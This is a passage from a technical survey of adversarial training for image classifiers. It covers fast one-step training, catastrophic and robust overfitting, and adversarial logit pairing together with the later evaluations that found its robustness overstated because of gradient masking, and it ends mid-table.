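On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used free training to train a network in about two days on four graphics processors. The network kept 43.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 2, a much smaller budget than the 16 used in the experiments above. At ε = 4, free training gave 31.8% accuracy, while training with two PGD steps gave 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Free training matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

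### One step from a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack didn't start at the clean image. They went back to FGSM and changed only the starting point. For each image, the defender draws a random perturbation within the budget, takes one signed gradient step from there, clips the result and updates the parameters. An epoch (one pass over the training data) takes the same amount of computation as in plain FGSM training.

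They also borrowed two methods from competitions to speed up ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and half-precision arithmetic. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8 with both methods. The PGD test used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the clean image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
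| One step of 8, random start | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but in their own CIFAR-10 results PGD training was 4.6 points better under attack when both had the same speed-ups. The evidence for their claim is stronger on MNIST, where they could verify small networks exactly. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of test digits were provably safe after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so a weak test can't explain the robustness there.

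Much of the time saved came from the new schedule, new arithmetic and a smaller network rather than from the one-step attack. With these changes, PGD training reached 45% accuracy under attack in 17.5 minutes, while the original PGD code took 83 hours on the same hardware. One-step training took 6.3 minutes. On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours and matched free training at ε = 2.

### Catastrophic overfitting

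Two of the one-step runs in the table ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for many epochs, then accuracy under PGD collapses within an epoch or two, while the network still resists the one-step attack. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

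They argue that the loss stops being close to linear around the training images, so the approximation behind FGSM fails. They measured linearity by the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and 0 when the gradients are at right angles. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which the network collapsed.

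Wong and colleagues had a different idea, that a random start helps by showing the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel change in PGD training to be exactly +ε or −ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% without the restriction, so variety of this kind doesn't seem to matter. What the random start does is shorten the average perturbation. For a step of size α, the mean squared change to a pixel is

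−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3

At ε = 8 and α = 10, the mean squared perturbation per pixel is 50.5, equivalent to a change of about 7.1 per pixel. At α = 16, the setting where training collapsed, it is 64 because a step that long always ends at +8 or −8. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start, when both runs stopped at their best point.

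Evidence from interventions also favours the linearity explanation. In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. When they added GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the cosine high during training, the collapse didn't happen even at ε = 32 or in runs of 200 epochs. The ImageNet results fit this explanation less well. At ε = 6, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result, although they ran this too few times to be sure.

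None of this explains why training moves into the curved region and stays there. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training and saved the network many times per epoch. The one-step and PGD directions drifted apart over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD fell only afterwards, as the linearity explanation predicts. Pan also saved a moving average of the parameters, which covers roughly the last 2,000 batches and stayed robust throughout the collapse. Along the straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Because the loss differs so little, it gives gradient descent almost no signal to return to the robust parameters.

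### Preventing the collapse

The simplest precaution is to run a short PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stop when accuracy drops. This saves the robustness gained so far but can leave the network undertrained. Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM run, stopped this way, had 38.9% accuracy under PGD and only 71.1% on clean images. Starting at a random point adds almost no computation, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the largest budget at which training works from 6 to only 9, and at a budget of 10, accuracy under attack was zero. GradAlign works at larger budgets but takes about three times as long as FGSM training because it has to differentiate a gradient.

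Later work has looked for the same effect with less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) adds noise to the image before the attack and attributes the benefit to better local linearity rather than more varied data. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the one-step perturbation during training, which takes 1.02 times as much computation as FGSM training. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, this method reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

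To counter collapse, Pan resets the parameters to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. The underlying one-step method also penalises differences between clean and attacked logits, and without resets it collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%, matching PGD training with weight averaging in about half the time. But four runs are little evidence of reliability, and Pan calculates that the result is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by an epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resetting doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the moving average eventually drifts too.

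### Robust overfitting

A strong training attack doesn't prevent the other kind of overfitting, which *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) calls robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained networks with PGD for much longer than necessary. Accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images, but on test images it peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images under PGD.

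| Dataset | ε (255 scale) | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so a defender who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The decline in accuracy under attack differs from catastrophic overfitting because it is gradual and appears under the same attack used in training. Robust overfitting shows only on images the network hasn't trained on, whereas a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. One-step training can suffer from both. When Rice and colleagues cut the FGSM step to 7 to avoid catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under attack still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

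Early stopping avoids most of the loss in robust accuracy caused by overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. With a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against a true peak of 53.3%. Early stopping also let plain PGD training match TRADES, a later method whose reported advantage had depended on stopping early. Penalising large weights, masking patches of images and blending pairs of images all did worse when training ran to the end, reaching at most 51.2%.

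Extra data was the only addition that clearly beat early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and their best network reached 59.8% accuracy. Accuracy swung widely from epoch to epoch, however, so the average at the end of training was only 52.9%. The defender therefore still had to choose when to stop. Images from a generative model can also serve as the extra data, provided the generator hasn't in effect copied the test set.

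Weight averaging also raised PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack in the benchmark results that Pan uses, from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. The benchmark already selects each network by validation accuracy, so this gain is in addition to that from early stopping, and some of it may be unrelated to overfitting. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, go further and continue training from the average. After each epoch they mix the old and new parameters, giving the old ones more weight as training goes on, and on CIFAR-10 the late decline disappears. Their theorem shows that mixing makes the network's predictions change less per epoch, but this would slow good and bad changes alike, so it doesn't explain why robustness in particular was being lost.

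No explanation of robust overfitting is as well supported as the linearity account of catastrophic overfitting. Excess capacity alone doesn't explain it, since Rice and colleagues found that wider networks did better both at their peak and at the end of training, though the gap between the two remained. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data, if the classes are well separated and the attack budget suits them. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that training will find them.

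*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes both failures to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Its measure of shared features falls sharply when one-step training collapses, but the loss of robustness might cause the loss of those features, rather than the reverse. Cevher reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker maximises a different objective, which would make the training attack part of the cause. Extra data also helps, which suggests that the limited number of training images contributes too.

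## How logit pairing works and what its authors reported

At the start of 2018, PGD training worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Under strong multi-step white-box attacks, networks with earlier ImageNet defences all misclassified about 99% of images. In March, Kannan and colleagues at Google Brain trained an ImageNet network with PGD and found that it helped only a little. They then proposed logit pairing, a penalty that pushes the logits of two images closer together. Their main version, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), pairs each clean image with its attacked copy. They also tried two versions that need no attacked images and take less computation.

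### The adversarial pairing loss

ALP keeps the equal mixture of clean and attacked images and adds a penalty. For a batch of m clean images x_1, …, x_m with attacked copies x_1′, …, x_m′, the defender minimises

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x_i′)‖²

J is the cross-entropy loss on the clean and attacked images, f(x) is the vector of logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared distance is the sum, over all classes, of the squared differences between the two sets of logits. Kannan and colleagues expected other distances, such as the sum of absolute differences, to work too.

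Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The clean image has logits (4, 1, 0) and its attacked copy has (2, 3, 0), so the attack has succeeded. The last column adds 5 to every attacked logit.

| | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 0 | 7, 8, 5 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
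| Squared distance from the clean logits | 0 | 8 | 83 |

Adding 5 changes none of the probabilities, so a penalty on the difference between probabilities would stay the same, but the ALP penalty rises from 8 to 83. ALP therefore penalises a difference between the averages of the two sets of logits as well as a difference between their predictions.

The penalty affects the logits of both images. In the example, it raises the attacked image's first logit and lowers its second, as the cross-entropy term does. But it lowers the clean image's first logit and raises its second, which works against the cross-entropy term. If both sets of logits moved to their midpoint, (3, 2, 0), the penalty would be zero and the network would classify both images correctly, but the clean image's probability for the correct class would fall from 0.94 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop when they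 used ALP on a small artificial dataset, and they suggest that forcing the logits to match in absolute size is too strict.

### Why pair an image with its own copy?

Kannan and colleagues explain the idea with a photograph of a cat. Adversarial training perturbs the photograph until the network classifies it as a dog, then trains the network to classify the perturbed image as a cat. The label links that image to cats in general, but nothing in the loss links it to the original photograph.

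Logit pairing penalises differences between the network's logits for a clean photograph and its logits for the attacked copy. If the clean photograph gets its highest logit for "cat" and its next highest for "lynx", the penalty pushes the attacked copy towards the same pattern, whereas cross-entropy depends only on the probability of "cat". Kannan and colleagues hypothesised that this would make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, rather than on the perturbation. One of their own control experiments makes this hypothesis harder to accept.

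### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

The control was clean logit pairing (CLP), which applies the same penalty to random pairs of clean images:

J_clean + λ · (2/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x_(i+m/2))‖²

The sum runs over the first half of the batch, and J_clean is the ordinary loss on clean images. The two images in a pair usually belong to different classes, so the penalty penalises differences the classifier needs. Kannan and colleagues wanted to know how much of ALP's benefit came from the penalty and how much from matching each image with its own copy. To their surprise, CLP alone gave high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN. Random pairs contain no information about which photograph an attacked image came from, so the cat explanation can't account for this result.

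They guessed that CLP made the logits smaller and so penalised overconfidence. To test this they penalised the size of the logits directly, a method they called logit squeezing. In the notation used above, the loss that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give for it is

J_clean + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i)‖

The two penalties are close relatives. Let z and z′ be the logits of two images drawn independently, and let z̄ be the average logit vector. Then

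E‖z − z′‖² = 2 E‖z − z̄‖²

E‖z‖² = E‖z − z̄‖² + ‖z̄‖²

CLP therefore penalises how far the logits spread around their average. Squeezing, if it uses the squared norm, penalises both that spread and the size of the average.

Under plain cross-entropy, a correctly classified image always has a lower loss if the gap between its logits grows, so there is no best finite value. A logit penalty creates one, as Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show for linear classifiers. With two classes and a single score z that is positive when the answer is right, one loss they study is

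0.9 · ln(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.1 · z²

This is lowest at a score of about 1.1, where the correct class has a probability of about 0.75. The analysis covers accuracy on ordinary and noisy data, so it explains why squeezed networks are less confident but not why they would resist an attacker.

Smaller logits don't make a network robust by themselves. If training halved every logit, every prediction would stay the same, on attacked images as well as clean ones. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, make this precise by treating the network as linear near the image. Under ℓ∞, the smallest perturbation that turns the true class y into class j is then about

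ε = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels and the bottom line adds up the absolute differences between them. Halving the logits halves both lines. A penalty helps only if it shrinks the gradients by more than it shrinks the gap between the logits, which is what Shafahi and colleagues observed in adversarially trained networks.

Squeezing did this only when they also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, a squeezed network trained without noise had only 64% accuracy on clean images and 0% under 40-step PGD. Training with noise alone gave about 11% under the same attack, and combining noise with squeezing gave 79%. Kannan and colleagues also needed noise for their best CLP results, and in their tests noise alone gave about 25% on MNIST.

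### Virtual adversarial training, label smoothing and mixup

The penalty in ALP most resembles virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, designed for datasets where most images have no label. Without a label there is no correct answer to attack, so they search for the small perturbation that most changes the network's own predicted probabilities, and then train the network to change them less. Their aim was a lower error rate on ordinary test images. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for clean probabilities p and perturbed probabilities q is

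Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

In the three-class example this is 1.06, both before and after adding 5 to the attacked logits.

Virtual adversarial training chooses the perturbation that maximises the divergence it then penalises, whereas the attack in ALP uses only the classification loss. Miyato and colleagues also treat the clean prediction as a fixed target, whereas ALP moves both the clean and adversarial logits.

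On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that virtual adversarial training improved on PGD training and that ALP did better still at several settings, though they give no accuracy figures. They suggest the KL divergence may give too little gradient when a network is very confident. For example, logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) have a KL divergence below 0.001 but a squared distance of 100. They also suggest matching the average logit may make training easier, even though the average does not affect the probabilities. They did not test either idea separately.

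Label smoothing trains the network on softened labels. With ten classes, the target might be 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 4.4. Logits of 104.4 and 100 give the same loss as 4.4 and 0, so label smoothing, unlike squeezing, limits the gaps between logits but not their size.

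Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced mixup in *mixup* (2017). It trains a classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the label 70% cat and 30% dog. In their ImageNet test at ε = 4 on the 255 scale, mixup raised accuracy under white-box FGSM from 9.3% to 24.8%, but under a ten-step attack only from 0.1% to 0.4%. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) also links mixup to protection against small attacks, which tend to be single-step.

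Kannan and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet with ResNet-101, a 101-layer residual network. Accuracy under white-box PGD was 0.1% with mixup, 1.6% with label smoothing and 30.2% with ALP. But only the ALP network was trained on attacked images, and they reported no PGD-trained ResNet-101 without pairing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pairing penalty from that of adversarial training.

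### Results on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet

The fairer test compares mixed PGD training with and without the penalty. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with perturbation budgets on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Dataset and training | ε | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mixed PGD | 76.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| MNIST, with ALP | 76.5 | 96.4 | 97.5 |
| SVHN, mixed PGD | 12 | 44.4 | 55.4 |
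| SVHN, with ALP | 12 | 46.9 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet, mixed PGD | 16 | 3.9 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet, with ALP | 16 | 27.9 | 46.7 |

The MNIST attack used 40 steps of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the SVHN attack used 10 steps of 3 on the 0-to-255 scale. The strength of the penalty, λ, made little difference within a broad range. Any value between about 0.2 and 1 worked on MNIST, and most values from 0.5 to 1 worked on SVHN, where values above 2 gave no benefit over adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 0.7 on SVHN.

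ImageNet training ran on 53 machines, and each update used gradients from 50 of them, computed on 32 images per machine. Kannan and colleagues first let the machines send gradients whenever they were ready, but many came from outdated parameters and training converged poorly. They then waited for gradients from 50 machines before each update.

They tested the ImageNet networks with eight kinds of attack, which used one or several steps, with or without a random start. All were targeted, either at a random class or at the class with the lowest predicted probability. They also varied the settings and reported the lowest accuracy across all attacks. This is better practice than relying on a single attack, but the longest attack had only 10 steps, each changing a pixel by at most 2. A pixel could therefore move at most 20 in a permitted range 32 wide, which left little room to recover from a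 bad start.

The paper's abstract describes the ImageNet result as a rise from 1.5% to 27.9%, but the 1.5% comes from an earlier one-step defence by Kurakin and colleagues. Pairing's gain over PGD training is 24 points, still far more than the 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN. The authors' explanation gives no reason to expect such a difference between datasets.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 72%, and calls this a slight dip. An ordinary network of the same design, Inception v3, reached about 78% in earlier experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, so the drop was probably about six percentage points.

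Kannan and colleagues also used adversarial examples from their ALP network to attack other networks in black-box tests. These examples cut the accuracy of a network trained with ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. The researchers think the examples transferred well because the ALP network had trained on multi-step attacks, while earlier black-box tests had used networks trained on one- or two-step attacks. ALP's own black-box accuracy was about the same, at 46.7% (the paper's text gives 47.1%). Changing the ALP network's architecture to ResNet-101 raised white-box accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% but lowered black-box accuracy from 46.7% to 36.0%.

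### Robustness at almost no cost

Logit squeezing and CLP, which take less compute than adversarial training, came close to its accuracy in tests by Kannan and colleagues. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2% for mixed PGD training, but its black-box accuracy was slightly higher, at 96.8% compared with 96.0%. On SVHN, CLP had 39.1% white-box and 55.8% black-box accuracy, compared with 44.4% and 55.4% for mixed PGD training. They report no ImageNet results for either method.

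These results attracted interest because PGD training required so much computation. CLP uses only the logits that the network has already computed, ten numbers per image on MNIST, and the extra computation doesn't grow with the size of the network or the image. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* argued that developers would be more likely to adopt a defence that added almost no computation, and that the prospects for security would be much better if it didn't make training much less efficient.

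Shafahi and colleagues used logit squeezing with a stronger penalty and more noise. Their best CIFAR-10 network had 92.7% clean accuracy and 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But the accuracy of a similar squeezed network fell from 52.3% to 40.9% when they ran the attack for 1,000 steps, so the apparent advantage over adversarial training depended on a short attack. Mosbach and colleagues had already reported much larger drops for both low-compute methods.

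Researchers have remained interested in logit penalties that need little computation. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) combines a penalty on the variance of the logits with a method that masks parts of the input, and reports accuracy close to that of TRADES under one strong attack, without adversarial training. The masking method alone had resisted standard gradient attacks but scored close to zero under the stronger one, so the combined defence would need tests with further attacks before it could be considered equal to TRADES.

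### The authors' own caveats

Kannan and colleagues did not present ALP as a finished defence. They acknowledged that, without certificates, they couldn't prove that their networks' true robustness was close to what they had measured. Certification methods at the time either couldn't handle networks that large or gave useful guarantees only for networks trained specifically to be certified. They also described the ℓ∞ limit as a simplification for benchmarking, since a real attacker on a vision system would probably make changes that a norm describes poorly.

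They considered their methods insufficient to secure a real system and warned that someone might develop attacks against these methods. They thought ALP might be adapted to such attacks, because the pairing penalty doesn't depend on PGD and a defender could combine it with any stronger attack developed later. Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced a released ALP network's ImageNet accuracy to 0.6% by using PGD with more steps.

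## Why the logit pairing results did not hold

Two groups re-tested logit pairing in 2018. Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Mosbach and colleagues tested ALP, CLP and logit squeezing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Both groups used PGD, as in the original tests, but ran it for more steps. Mosbach and colleagues also tried larger steps and many more starting points. CLP and logit squeezing gave almost no protection. ALP kept a small advantage over adversarial training in only some settings.

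### More steps against the released network

Kannan and colleagues published evaluation code that ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100, accuracy dropped substantially. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if it converged.

With a budget of 16 on the 255 scale and a random target class for each image, the attack made the network predict the target class 98.6% of the time. The network classified 0.6% of images correctly. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget. Engstrom and colleagues found that PGD generally needed more steps to succeed on the ALP network than on the undefended one, so ALP had slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

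They also plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice around individual images. One axis was the sign of the gradient, which is the direction FGSM moves in, and the other was a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was lower close to the image and bumpier than the ordinary network's. This may explain why attacks with few steps failed, but the plots don't prove it, because a slice covers only two of the thousands of directions an attacker can move in.

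### The reply from Kannan and colleagues

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. According to the attack's code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the tested network was a 50-layer residual network for 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. The ImageNet results in Kannan and colleagues' paper were for Inception v3 and ResNet-101.

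Mosbach and colleagues point out a more important difference, which is that Kannan and colleagues had trained the tested network on clean examples. Engstrom and colleagues write the ALP loss in this form:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x′) )

where D is the distance between the logits. The attacked copy x′ appears only in the pairing penalty. The version that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended also includes the cross-entropy loss on x′, as in mixed adversarial training.

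The 0.6% therefore doesn't apply to the network that scored 27.9% in the paper. Even with the reply, the 27.9% remains in doubt, because it was measured with attacks of at most ten steps and outsiders couldn't run longer attacks on the unreleased networks. The nearest substitute is a Tiny ImageNet network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with the recommended loss, which had an accuracy of 26.3% under ten steps of PGD and 13.5% under their strongest attack. If the unreleased networks behaved similarly, they had some robustness, but much less than the paper reported.

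### Objections to the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues had three criticisms of ALP's design and testing, all based on the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues:

- ALP minimises the loss on clean images, while the worst-case objective uses only attacked ones.
- Kannan and colleagues trained against targeted attacks. These lower the loss for a chosen wrong class, whereas the inner maximum in the worst-case objective raises the loss for the true class.
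- They tested ImageNet networks only against targeted attacks, which supports a weaker claim.

The experiments by Mosbach and colleagues partly test the two criticisms about training. The table gives percentage accuracy on Tiny ImageNet for networks trained without pairing. The test-time attack used random target classes, 400 steps and 100 restarts.

| Training images | Attack used in training | Clean | Under attack |
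|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half attacked | Least likely class | 46.3 | 9.4 |
| Half clean, half attacked | Untargeted | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| Attacked only | Least likely class | 41.2 | 16.3 |
| Attacked only | Untargeted | 19.6 | 12.5 |

With mixed training, switching to untargeted attacks nearly doubled accuracy under attack, as Engstrom and colleagues had predicted. Dropping the clean images also helped when the training attacks targeted the least likely class. But making both changes worked less well than making either one alone, and clean accuracy fell to 19.6%, so the network may have been unable to fit such hard training data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropping the clean images made almost no difference. ALP does depart from the worst-case objective, as its critics say, but following that objective more closely doesn't reliably make a network more robust.

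### Gradient masking

The bumpy loss surface is an example of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that a gradient can be useless to an attacker because it is too small, too noisy or points the wrong way. The defender may cause any of these problems unintentionally.

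*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, as distinct from masking that a network learns during training. A designer might, for example, add a step that has no derivative or change each input at random. Logit pairing does neither. The attacker can compute the network's gradients exactly, but an attack that follows them often gets stuck before it finds an input that the network misclassifies.

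A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the input is a single number, which the attacker can change by up to 8 in either direction. There are two classes, so the classifier is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss runs in straight lines between these points:

| Change | −8 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

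Any change of about 6 or more fools the classifier. But if PGD starts at the clean input and takes steps of 1, it climbs to the small peak at 2 and then goes back and forth across it. It never reaches 6, so an evaluator who ran only this attack would record the input as robust.

The attacker has three ways out:

- **More restarts.** A random start above 4 leads uphill to the adversarial examples. A quarter of the permitted range lies above 4, so ten random starts all fail only about 6% of the time.
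- **Larger steps.** With a step of 5, PGD jumps from 0 to 5, over the dip, and the next step takes it to the edge of the range at 8.
- **More steps.** If PGD starts at 4.3 with a step of 0.1, it needs 17 steps to fool the classifier. A ten-step attack would stop too early, even though it was moving in the right direction.

More steps help only if they keep increasing the loss, which seems to have been the case for most images on the network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. If the attack gets stuck at a low local maximum, the attacker needs larger steps or new starting points. With thousands of pixels, good starting points can be rare. If one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, ten restarts will miss it 99% of the time, while 10,000 restarts will almost certainly find it.

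Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how badly the gradient at the clean input predicts the loss elsewhere in the permitted region:

γ = max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

In the example above, the gradient at the clean input predicts a loss of 0.50 at a change of 8, but the true loss is 1.20, so γ is 0.70. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10, and their accuracy was 0.0% under a strong attack. With four or more PGD steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

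Gradient masking has continued to mislead evaluators. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found an extremely spiky loss surface in a newer defence that applies random processing to each input. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum still hindered the attack.

### Ten thousand restarts

Kannan and colleagues had released no CLP or squeezing networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding Gaussian noise to the images as Kannan and colleagues had. They then tried different combinations of step size and number of steps to find strong settings for PGD, and repeated the attack from many random starts.

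On MNIST, the usual attack setting of 40 steps of 2.55 on the 255 scale was a poor choice. The stronger attack used 200 steps of 50, each almost two-thirds of the budget of 76.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images.

| Training | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| CLP | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
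| Mixed PGD training | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| PGD training, attacked images only | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The adversarially trained networks also lost about seven percentage points of accuracy, so the original attack had made them, too, look more robust than they were. But they kept 88% accuracy under an attack that reduced the squeezed network to 5%.

For individual images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of each of the 10,000 runs against the CLP network. They marked a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, above which a network with ten classes always misclassifies the image. Above that loss, the true class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine must have a higher one. For some images, PGD reached a loss that high only from a good starting point, so an evaluator who ran it once would probably have counted those images as robust.

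The two low-compute methods did no better on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 16, an attack with 400 steps and 100 restarts cut the accuracy of logit squeezing from 27.0% to 1.7% and that of CLP from 2.8% to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods ended below 1%. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked an ALP network for Tiny ImageNet that Kannan and colleagues had first trained on the full ImageNet and later released. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% when the attack used more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts.

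### An attack that doesn't use gradients

If masked gradients caused the high scores, an attack that ignores gradients should do well without thousands of restarts. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Square Attack* on the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had published. Their attack starts by adding random vertical stripes to the image. It then picks a square at random, moves all its pixels up or down to the limit of the budget, and keeps the change only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on. In the one-dimensional example, a search like this could jump straight from the small peak at 2 to any change above 4.6, where the loss is higher.

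One run of up to 20,000 queries cut MNIST accuracy to 2.6% for squeezing and 6.1% for CLP. PGD with 10,000 restarts took up to two million gradient steps per image to get similar results. On CIFAR-10 the attack was weaker than PGD with restarts, but it still left squeezing at 7.2% accuracy, far below the original 27.0%. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't a fully independent check. But the two attacks search in such different ways that their agreement is good evidence of masking.

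Black-box attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs have the same problem, because even an accurate estimate of a misleading gradient points the attack in the wrong direction. Mosbach and colleagues measured 54.1% accuracy for the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing after a single run of one such attack, SPSA.

Shafahi and colleagues disagreed that squeezing works only by masking. They attacked one of their own CIFAR-10 networks with several random restarts and found that accuracy levelled off after nine. They also raised the budget to 50, reasoning that a working attack with so much freedom should reduce accuracy to zero, but accuracy remained at 14.5%. By that standard the attack failed, so these results don't rule out masking, and nine restarts may also be too few. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mosbach and colleagues, a single run with more and larger steps had already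 cut squeezing's accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, so testing restarts alone could miss the main weakness. However, Shafahi and colleagues used a stronger penalty and more noise, so their network may have had some real robustness that the others lacked.

### What was left of adversarial logit pairing

ALP was more robust than the other two methods when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent under their strongest PGD attack. They trained the Tiny ImageNet networks against attacks that targeted the least likely class.

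| Dataset | Training images | Without ALP | With ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
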